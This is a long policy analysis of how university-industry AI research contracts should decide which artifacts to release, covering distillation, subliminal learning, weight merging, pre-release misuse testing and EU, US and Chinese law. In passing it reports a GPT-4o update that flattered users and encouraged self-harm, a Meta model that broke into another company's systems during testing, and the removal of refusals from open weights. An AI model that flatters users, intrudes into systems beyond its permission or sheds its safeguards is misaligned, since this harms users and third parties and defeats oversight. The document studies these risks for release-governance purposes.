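**Scaling laws** are curves that developers fit to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Sinha and colleagues used the form *L* = *E* + *A*/*T*^*α*, where *L* is the model's prediction error, *T* is the number of training steps and the other three numbers come from the fit. Suppose a team fits this curve to training runs on transcripts and gets an *E* of 1.8, an *A* of 60 and an *α* of 0.5. The error would be 2.4 after 10,000 steps and 2.1 after 40,000, and would never fall below 1.8. Nobody could recover a conversation from those three numbers, but a competitor could use them to estimate how much more training would be worth paying for.

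Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, fitted a similar curve to cost. It predicts that their recipe can match an older Qwen model with about $4,400 of computing. The PBOS agreement lists "mathematical equations" as open science, and a fitted curve is an equation. The parties could agree to publish the equation's general form but require the company's approval to publish any constants fitted to private data.

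**Benchmarks** can contain private records even after editing. A team might replace the names and products in a real negotiation, but someone who took part could still recognize the deal from the sequence of offers. The team could keep such a test on the company's machines and publish only the scores.

**Training logs** range from harmless to very revealing. A log of the average error at each step reveals little, but some logs also record file names, samples of the model's output or the error on each document. Anyone with a list of errors by document can see what the model trained on without using membership inference.

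The second half of the PBOS claim is therefore true for architectures but false for some artifacts that teams make by counting, fitting or copying private data. A better test is whether the team could have made the same file without access to the company's data. Failing this test is a good reason for the company to check a file before release. It shouldn't make the file secret, because even a learning rate chosen on private data would fail.

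### Synthetic data, distillation and merging

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher was trained on company transcripts, its outputs might repeat parts of them, even if the student is never trained on the transcripts directly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes distillation as indirect training on the teacher's original dataset.

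Removing sensitive text from the answers may not be enough. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it generate data. They filtered out references to the animal and trained a student model on the rest, and the student acquired the same preference. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

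Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a text and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2 percent. In a similar experiment, a student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

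Researchers still dispute how often subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. But the effect was much weaker between different models. When the teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14 percent of students did, with a median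 gain of 2.5 points. The risk therefore seems highest when the teacher and student share a base model, which is common within one project.

None of these experiments passed a customer's record from teacher to student. The marketplace has more reason to worry about skills than about records, since a student might learn to bargain from a private teacher whose answers never mention bargaining, and people reading the data would be unlikely to notice. In some of the Pythia experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency, and the students still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect.

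In another kind of distillation, the student model generates the training text and the teacher model supplies only next-token probabilities. The saved text contains nothing the teacher generated, so an auditor could examine every training document and still miss the teacher's involvement.

Tracing every model's full ancestry would be impractical. Qin and colleagues' data pool includes 290 billion tokens of scientific papers processed with a GPT model and 440 billion processed with a Qwen model, and outsiders can't inspect everything those models learned from. If any unknown ancestor made a model proprietary, a university could release very little. The contract should require tracing only the sponsor's data and the models trained on it, and should specify whether those models' outputs and probabilities count as company data.

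Merging creates a different problem. Developers can average the weights of related models without any further training, and Luo and colleagues made their final model by averaging six checkpoints. Suppose a team combines 90 percent of a public model with 10 percent of a private one. If a certain weight is 0.50 in the public model and 0.70 in the private one, it is 0.52 in the merged model. Anyone with the public model can reverse the calculation:

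(0.52 − 0.9 × 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.70

Publishing the merged model would come close to publishing the private one, although rounding would add small errors. A small private share therefore doesn't make a merged model safe to release. The contract should treat it as private if any of the models merged into it is private.

### How training stages run together

The training-stage rule needs a clear end to pretraining. Recent technical reports use different names for the later part of the work and give it very different amounts of data:

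| Model | Earlier training | Later training | Later share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion tokens | 50 billion, called mid-training | 1 percent |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 15 trillion | About 2 trillion, called continued pretraining | 12 percent |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 15 trillion | About 4 trillion, called continued pretraining | 21 percent |
| daVinci-LLM 3B | 6 trillion | 2 trillion, called stage 2 of pretraining | 25 percent |
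| Puro-2B | 439 billion | 960 billion, called phase 2 of pretraining | 69 percent |

The kind of data doesn't clearly separate pretraining from post-training either. Question-and-answer text made up 30 percent of the first half of daVinci-LLM's second stage and 70 percent of the second half. That is 1 trillion tokens, or one-eighth of all its pretraining. The data pool for this stage includes at least 171 billion tokens from collections whose names contain "SFT", short for supervised finetuning. Qin and colleagues call this stage pretraining, but an engineer could reasonably call it post-training because it uses instruction data.

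Reinforcement learning blurs the difference in cost between pretraining and post-training. When pretraining used nearly all the computing, the training-stage rule made the expensive part open and kept a cheap finishing step proprietary. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model put post-training at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, but few developers publish such a figure. Token counts don't help much in estimating it, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own text and may make many attempts at one problem.

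The stages also affect one another. Luo and colleagues changed the order of the data in the second pretraining phase and averaged the last checkpoints, and the improvement remained after they finetuned the original and modified models in the same way. A released base model can therefore contain part of what makes the finished product good.

Vague stage names also leave room for abuse. A company that wants to keep a model proprietary could call the model's last round of training post-training, and a university that wants to release the model could call that round pretraining. The parties can prevent this by listing the planned checkpoints in the contract and stating which one is the base model.

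### Seven checkpoints under both rules

Suppose the marketplace and a university build a bargaining agent together. They use public text for the tokenizer and save seven checkpoints:

1. They pretrain a model on public web text.
2. They train checkpoint 1 further on public text, half of it questions and answers.
3. They train a copy of checkpoint 2 to predict the next token in the company's transcripts.
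4. They finetune another copy of checkpoint 2 on public example conversations.
5. They improve checkpoint 4 with reinforcement learning, by having it bargain against checkpoint 3.
6. They pretrain a small new model on text that checkpoint 3 generated, after removing everything about bargaining.
7. They average the weights of checkpoints 3 and 4, giving checkpoint 3 a share of 10 percent.

"Disputed" marks the cases in which two competent auditors could disagree:

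| Checkpoint | Data-exposure rule | Training-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public pretraining | Release | Release |
| 2. Public questions and answers | Release | **Disputed** |
| 3. Company transcripts | Keep | **Disputed** |
| 4. Public finetuning | Release | Keep |
| 5. Bargaining against a private model | **Disputed** | Keep |
| 6. Text from a private model | **Disputed** | Release |
| 7. Merged model | **Disputed** | **Disputed** |

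The disputes over checkpoints 2 and 3 are about what to call their training stages. One auditor might call both continued pretraining because the model is still predicting the next token. Another might disagree, citing the instruction data in checkpoint 2 and the specialised purpose of checkpoint 3. Under the first auditor's reading, checkpoint 3 would be released even though it was trained directly on private transcripts.

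Checkpoint 5 is hard to classify under the data-exposure rule because the company's data reached it only through its opponent in the simulated games, checkpoint 3. One auditor would say that checkpoint 5 trained on simulated games, while the other would say that it learned from a model trained on company transcripts. The signed PBOS agreement doesn't make checkpoint 5 open, because checkpoint 3 is not a publicly available tool. The company has a good case for keeping checkpoint 5 proprietary, since the games reward whatever works against a realistic marketplace opponent.

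Checkpoint 6 has a stronger case for release. It starts from new random weights, which should weaken subliminal learning, and the team can search the generated text for passages from the transcripts. But the student could still learn a great deal from the content of 100 billion tokens of a private model's output. The training-stage rule would allow checkpoint 6 to be released without any checks, because this is the new model's first training.

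An auditor who reads the data-exposure rule literally could say that the merging that produced checkpoint 7 involves no training, and the training-stage rule has no category for an average of two stages. The parties should keep checkpoint 7 private because the data-exposure rule makes checkpoint 4 public, and anyone could subtract checkpoint 4 from checkpoint 7 to recover a close copy of checkpoint 3.

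Each rule leaves three checkpoints in dispute, but the disputes differ. Under the training-stage rule, the parties can settle most of them by naming the base model in advance, though this would not stop the release of a base model trained on a lot of private data. The data-exposure rule handles direct training on company data well. Its disputes all involve indirect exposure, so the contract needs separate wording for outputs, opponents and merged weights.

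### What transfer logs can and cannot prove

The transfer logs that Bergemann and colleagues rely on record which files left the company's servers, but not what was used to make those files, so they can't show whether checkpoint 6 was trained from checkpoint 3 or from a public model. Auditors could also overlook a tokenizer file, and someone could send three fitted constants in an email.

Transfer logs are therefore not enough to audit the data-exposure rule. They are even less use for the training-stage rule, which depends on what happened before the transfer. Both rules need a record for each checkpoint that lists:

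- the weights it started from, including any that the team merged
- the datasets and the source of the tokenizer
- any models that generated data, supplied probabilities, graded answers or acted as opponents
- the stage that the contract assigns to it

The team has to keep these records while it trains, because outsiders can rarely reconstruct them later. Even well-documented projects have gaps. In Islam and Zaman's audit, only 3 of the 14 fully open entries met the requirement to report how much of the data came from each subject area or type of source, and none of the 27 open-weight entries did.

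A company that doesn't trust the records could add a statistical check based on Banaei and colleagues' experiment. Before training begins, it would choose a few hundred matched pairs of transcripts and flip a coin to decide which transcript in each pair may enter the training data. If it later suspects that a supposedly public model was trained on the transcripts, it can compare the probabilities that this model and an earlier public checkpoint assign to them. If the permitted transcripts gained more in probability than the withheld ones, the model was probably trained on them. In the OLMo experiment, 87 pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting such training when an earlier checkpoint was used for comparison, though a larger model or a different kind of text might need more. Banaei and colleagues tested only direct training on the documents, so finding no difference would not rule out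 distillation from a private model.

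## Checking for misuse and legal limits before release

A contract can settle who owns a model but leave open whether anyone should publish it. Suppose a university and a company pretrain a model on public code and web text, and it turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. PBOS would treat the model as open science because it contains no private records, so the university would have promised to release it. The marketplace's bargaining agent would stay closed, although it could do little harm to outsiders beyond leaking some of its training data.

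When a university and a company negotiate a research contract, they mostly consider losses they would suffer themselves, such as a missed patent or a lost lead over competitors. Neither represents third parties who could be harmed if the results were misused, such as a hospital whose records an attacker locks up. Someone therefore has to check separately for harm to third parties before release, and then check what the law allows.

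### Why weights need a stricter check

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model for download, but existing copies would keep working. A developer also cannot see how people use their copies.

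Nobody can undo a release of weights, so waiting has a value that it lacks for a hosted model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model is worth 10 to research but has a 5 percent chance of enabling harm of 300. The expected value of releasing it at once is 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5. If the developer instead offers three months of monitored access first, the delay cuts the research benefit to 8, but if the model is dangerous, the developer has an 80 percent chance of finding out and keeping the weights. It then releases the model in 96 percent of cases, including the 1 percent in which it misses a real danger, so the expected value is 0.96 × 8 − 0.01 × 300 = 4.68.

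Holding a model back protects people only until somebody else releases a similar one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite an estimate that the gap averages about three months. Even three months can help if defenders use the time to repair their systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose, after the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

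### Misuse risks by artifact

Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers should judge the openness of each component of an AI system separately, because opening one component can serve a goal that opening another would undermine. The same approach suits a research contract, which already lists artifacts individually.

The training-stage rule would release the base model, which hasn't yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, and keep the safer tuned model private. This is a fault in the rule, but releasing the tuned model instead wouldn't fix it, because research has repeatedly shown that people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals. Tuned models also follow instructions better, so they can be more convenient for everyone, including people who want to misuse them. Whichever version the parties plan to release, a reviewer should ask what it can do without its refusals.

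The cost of hardware gives some protection against misuse. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculate in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, takes at least eight processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in total. That would deter a casual user, but not a government or a successful criminal group. However, smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer.

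Both release rules would open the training code and methods. These pose a slower and less direct risk than weights do, because anyone using them still needs data and computing, but a good method can improve many models, including ones that don't exist yet. Holding back every technique that makes training cheaper would be impractical, since nearly all machine-learning research would qualify. A sensible review would concentrate on material that teaches a model a particular dangerous skill, such as a large set of automatically graded hacking exercises. The rest of the code could be released as planned.

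Datasets can harm people even if no one trains a model on them. Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Filtering creates a less obvious hazard, because a team that removes dangerous documents from its training data is left with a collection of them. The team can publish the filtering code and either delete the collection or store it securely.

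Tests of dangerous knowledge have a similar problem, because they may contain correct answers. A university could publish the scores and a general description, and give the questions only to researchers it has vetted. Papers that reveal a serious weakness in a model already in use may also need a short delay while the developer fixes the weakness. The university should set the end date, because letting the sponsor extend the delay would put the fundamental research exclusion at risk.

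| Artifact | Main risk to outsiders | Narrower way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Dangerous abilities with no refusals | Research access on the developer's machines |
| Tuned weights | The same abilities in a more convenient form | Monitored access; fine-tuning on the developer's machines |
| Architecture | Little beyond general progress | Seldom needed |
| General training code | Helps others build capable models | Seldom needed |
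| Exercises that teach a dangerous skill | Other developers can train the same skill | Vetted researchers only |
| Training data | Illegal, personal or hazardous material | A list of sources; supervised searches |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Hazardous answers | Published scores; questions for vetted researchers |

Neither release rule follows this pattern, because a model's ability to cause harm doesn't depend much on whose data it learned from or at which stage of training.

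### Filtering and testing before release

Developers would have an easier decision if they could build a capable model that never learned the dangerous material. Some evidence suggests they can, at least in biology. Casper and colleagues report that two teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering the pretraining data. One team, O'Brien and colleagues, used less than 1 percent of the model's training compute on the filter, though it also removed many harmless documents.

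But the filter that OpenAI researchers applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole area of science than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language. The studies are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. Filtering may also be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. And a model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed.

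For a research agreement, the timing of the filter matters as much as its success rate, because a team cannot add it after pretraining without retraining the model. If a university hopes to publish a base model, the initial project plan should describe the filter.

Developers can also test how much harm a finished model could do in the worst case. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers measured how capable the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if someone prepared it for misuse. Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this modified version still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open models.

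The American company Thinking Machines took a similar approach to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests in 17 languages, tests by four outside organisations, and tests of versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It acknowledged that the models were not the most capable at the frontier, and that its approach would have to change as later models came closer.

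Both companies measured the added risk against models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it works badly as a permanent standard. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, all ten can pass the test even though the total increase in danger is large. A university could reduce this problem by also setting a fixed limit, such as a level of hacking ability above which it won't publish weights.

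There is no generally accepted test for a contract to adopt. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which cover choosing training data, resisting tampering, testing altered models, releasing models in stages, and tracking copies after release. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage of access to the next. A contract that calls for "appropriate safety testing" would leave the parties to argue about these questions when the model is finished.

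### The safety case for openness

Secrecy has safety costs too. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), a statement from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the fully open Olmo models, argues that outsiders need evidence as well as assurances from the developer. It gives examples of research that used more than a model's outputs:

- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights, internal representations and training data to study demographic bias in medical uses. They also examined whether models really rely on information up to their stated cutoff dates.
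- Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make progress look greater than it is.
- Scientists in Texas and at Northeastern searched the training data to investigate how models reason about drug names.

The study of test questions is directly relevant to safety, because an inflated score can mislead the people deciding whether to release a model. These examples support opening the data and checkpoints of research models such as Olmo, but they don't establish that the most capable models need to be equally open. Researchers can often study a general problem in a weaker model and then check whether it also occurs in a stronger one.

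Some safety research depends on access to model weights. Thinking Machines says that without studying open models directly, researchers would not understand how shallow refusals are, and it compares this work to crash-testing cars. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. If outsiders could not examine such models, developers would be the only ones checking their safety.

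The case against concentrating power is broader. Ben Brooks argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that keeping open models permanently behind closed ones would leave everyone renting an essential technology from a few companies. Those companies could raise prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves, and users could do little about it. When the article was published, developers had already shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. An article in Just Security adds that most universities and governments will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, so they will build on open ones.

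Brooks would allow restrictions only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is out of date for cybersecurity, because by April 2026 Mythos Preview could write working attacks without human guidance. His broader argument still holds, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, but the evidence he asked for now exists in at least one field.

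His position is closer to that of Thinking Machines than the titles suggest. He would accept outside evaluations before release and a written decision that weighs the foreseeable risks. Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access in stages and to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also look for a path between fully open and fully closed.

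One intermediate stage lets outsiders fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and academics can do much more than send prompts. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this arrangement. Academics also remain dependent on the developer, who may not want to help them check an embarrassing finding. A university that accepts hosted access instead of a release should have the contract guarantee access for a set period, preferably until well after the paper is published.

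### European duties on general-purpose models

The legal checks mainly concern trained models. Publishing an architecture or ordinary training code seldom triggers them, apart from export controls.

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which include nearly all large language models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

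Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required. A company that trains an open model on a private dataset must therefore describe the data in general terms, even if nobody outside the company sees the dataset itself.

The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, so the larger Apertus 1.5 model needed about:

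6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴

That is just below the threshold, and a frontier model is likely to be well above it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

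These duties fall on whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, including by uploading it to a public download site. Under PBOS, a university that released a frontier model trained on public text could become its provider, and would then be responsible for years of risk management that few universities could carry out. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a university would find it hard to rely on that exclusion after releasing a model under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially.

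Most academic projects have less to worry about. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A laboratory that tunes an open model on marketplace transcripts would normally use far less.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to publish a report on it, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require permission to release a model. It also doesn't count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a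 model as release, so a company can usually let academics test an unreleased model before publishing the report.

The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Nobel and colleagues, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met its requirements, because they can't update or control copies after release. SB 53 has no comparable obstacle to open weights.

Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets. It applies to generative AI offered to the public in California, free or paid, and has no minimum size. Bergemann and colleagues never named the marketplace in their negotiation. If the marketplace had offered the trained model to the public, a confidentiality clause would not have excused the developer from identifying where the transcripts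 came from.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 exempted academic research at accredited universities. Lawmakers have since amended the Act, so a New York university should check the final wording before relying on the exemption.

### American export rules

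In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of some closed models to the list of controlled exports, as entry 4E091. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. On 19 November 2026 a new rule on advanced chips and remote access to them formally removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

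So the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, and technology and software that are already public are also generally outside the export regulations. But unpublished weights can still need a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used, and the Commerce Department can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter. It used such a letter in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Formally, the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

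Lawyers questioned whether the letter was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends prompts and reads the answers receives none of the model's underlying technology, so this access is probably not an export. Handing over the weights is more likely to count as one, because the weights and the architecture together are the working model. A university laboratory that holds a company's unreleased weights is therefore more exposed to such a letter than one that uses the model through an API.

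It is unclear whether a letter could also stop a university from publishing its own weights. The regulations cover the weights until publication, after which most of them no longer apply. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has also lost control of the weights by then. A ban on publication might violate the First Amendment, but Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is uncertain whether weights count as speech. A university that received such a letter would be unwise to publish the weights before resolving these legal questions.

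### The voluntary federal review

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order states that nothing in the section on this review authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

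The White House finalised the details of its AI review in August but didn't publish them. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the review covered. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might be reviewed later if their capabilities improve sharply.

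MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the exemption. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, only version 1.2 would avoid review, even though Meta could never recall it once the weights were published. This is a good objection, and because of the exemption, a university releasing an open model can't assume the government has checked it.

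With closed models, the problem for academics is delay. If a laboratory with early access counts as a trusted partner, it may have to wait up to 30 days while the government examines the model. The research plan should allow for that time.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's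 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption applies to technology that is already public, so a university outside China could keep using Qwen weights that Alibaba has published. But if the university worked with a Chinese company on a new model in one of the listed categories, the exemption might not cover the first release, because the technology would not be public until then. If the company sent the university unpublished weights or code, that would be an earlier export and could need registration, even if both sides intended to publish everything at the end.

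### Which rules can override a promise to publish

A contract can't oblige a party to break the law, but only some of these rules can prevent a release. Most of the others require extra work before the release.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Effect on a promise to publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires documents and risk controls; the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal of a model with systemic risk |
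| California SB 53 | In force | Requires published reports; no permission needed |
| California AB 2013 | In force | Requires a data summary, which can override a promise of secrecy |
| New York RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| US export rules | No list entry for weights; individual letters possible | A licence requirement can block transfers; its power to block publication is untested |
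| US federal review | Voluntary | None by itself |
| China's export controls | Draft, with advance registration | Registration can delay an export now; a final rule could block one |

The voluntary review is the easiest one to mishandle, because the law doesn't force the company to delay publication. If a company promises the university that it will publish on 1 June and then misses that date to give the government 30 days with the model, it has broken its promise unless the contract allows for the review. The same applies to a company that waits because it is worried about misuse. A university that wants its partner to be free to act on such worries has to write that freedom into the agreement and limit how long the company can delay.

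## Writing the release schedule: a worked agreement

Companies and academics have often shared results without drawing a single line between open and proprietary ones. Some have agreed that nobody will own the results, others to publish immediately or on a fixed date, or to give access only to approved researchers. Most precedents come from genetics and drug research, where these arrangements have run long enough to show how they turn out.

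### Research that no member may own

A single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a place in human DNA where one letter varies between people. In April 1999 a group of drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, formed the SNP Consortium to look for them. It planned to spend $45 million over two years looking for 300,000 and to post its finds online every month, Bioprocess Online (1999) reported. The main American database held about 4,000 SNPs at the time.

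According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), the SNP Consortium filed provisional patent applications to establish when it had made each discovery, but would not let any of them become a patent. BioWorld put the consortium's eventual total at more than 1.4 million SNPs, all free to use. The consortium reached that total partly because DNA sequences from the public Human Genome Project let it work much faster than planned.

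The companies could afford to give the SNPs away because they sold drugs. According to *Genomics in the public domain*, they also hoped regulators would accept a genetic test more readily if any scientist could check the markers it used.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), founded in 2003, took a similar approach to three-dimensional protein structures. It also makes chemical probes, molecules that block a particular protein so that researchers can see what the protein does. By 2013 it had produced 1,195 structures and 452 papers (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017, *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*). An outside evaluation found its economic effects much harder to measure, because many other groups contribute to any new drug.

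Under SGC's *Open Science Policy*, its scientists may not patent their results, and each project must announce its expected public outputs at the start. Companies may still patent what they make from those outputs in their own laboratories. Members pay for influence over the research instead of ownership. For 5 million euros, a member can nominate proteins for study, fill seats on the board and scientific committees, and place its own staff in SGC laboratories, according to SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*.

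Nominating a protein could show competitors what a company was working on. Markus Perkmann and Henri Schildt, who studied the SGC, found that it combined the companies' requests, which made it harder to tell who had asked for what. An AI consortium would need something similar, because competitors could learn as much from a developer's questions as from the answers.

The SGC's best-known probe, JQ1, blocks proteins called bromodomains. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* (Lee, 2015) reports that GlaxoSmithKline registered the first clinical trial of a drug against these proteins 16 months after the main paper on JQ1. By early 2015 there were twelve such trials, mostly from small companies. *Open Science Meets Stem Cells* counts more than 100 patents on other molecules that target bromodomains. Open early research didn't prevent companies from owning later products. But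 Lee worked for the SGC, and nobody knows how many of the trials would have happened without the probe.

In AI, this arrangement suits work that every developer needs and none sells, such as test sets or tools for tracing data. SGC (2026) describes open machine-learning challenges on shared drug-discovery data. The SAIR Foundation's *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* proposes models with open weights and code for mathematicians, and says contributors should agree at the outset who owns joint work. It is an invitation to take part, so there are no results to judge yet. A study of training methods is a worse fit, because a developer would be paying for something its rivals could use in their next training run.

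### Releasing results immediately or on a fixed date

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put human DNA sequences in the public domain as soon as possible. At some centres, assembled stretches of more than 1,000 letters would go online automatically every day, according to the US Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

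*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied a small worm and shared data early to coordinate their work and catch mistakes. The Bermuda Principles became a model for later genomics projects, but in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every three months because of technical problems. A 1992 American rule had allowed six months and caused little conflict. In a release schedule, a slower deadline that everyone can meet may be more useful than a fast one that people miss.

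The Bermuda meeting also shows who has to agree to a release schedule. Francis Collins, who led the American side, later recalled that most people in the room had no authority to make the decision. The principles took hold because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, made them a condition of their grants. Bergemann and colleagues are right to want scientists in the negotiations, but the people who control the money have to take part too.

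No funder has that power over a frontier developer spending its own money. Immediate release could still work for parts of a joint project, such as corrections to a public test set. A fixed release date is more realistic for valuable results. The five-year protection in the Genesis Mission templates would be very long for a training method, which a developer can use within months.

### Access for approved researchers

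Some data is too sensitive to post online but useful enough to share with scientists who apply for access. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, in which drug companies work with American research centres, collects brain scans, genetic data and other patient records and shares them this way. De Vrueh and Crommelin (2017) report more than 14 million downloads and over 750 publications that cite the data, so an application process doesn't have to keep the number of users small.

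Access conditions can also be temporary. The International HapMap Project, which mapped common patterns of DNA variation, initially required researchers to accept terms intended to keep the data in the public domain. In December 2004, before the map was complete, the project released all its data to the public, according to the Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004).

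The Department of Energy templates let the parties restrict access to high-risk AI artifacts, but don't specify who approves applicants. If the developer does, it could turn away a researcher who has criticised its models. A better contract would give the decision to a small committee, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a short list of permitted reasons for refusal.

### The register as a drafting tool

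The artifact register in the Genesis templates is an optional attachment with no column for a release date. Adding one would make the register a release schedule that the parties can enforce. The register should also record what each artifact was made from and who is responsible for publishing it. Microsoft's template for open models includes the web address where the trained model will appear. This is worth copying because someone then has to think about hosting before the project ends.

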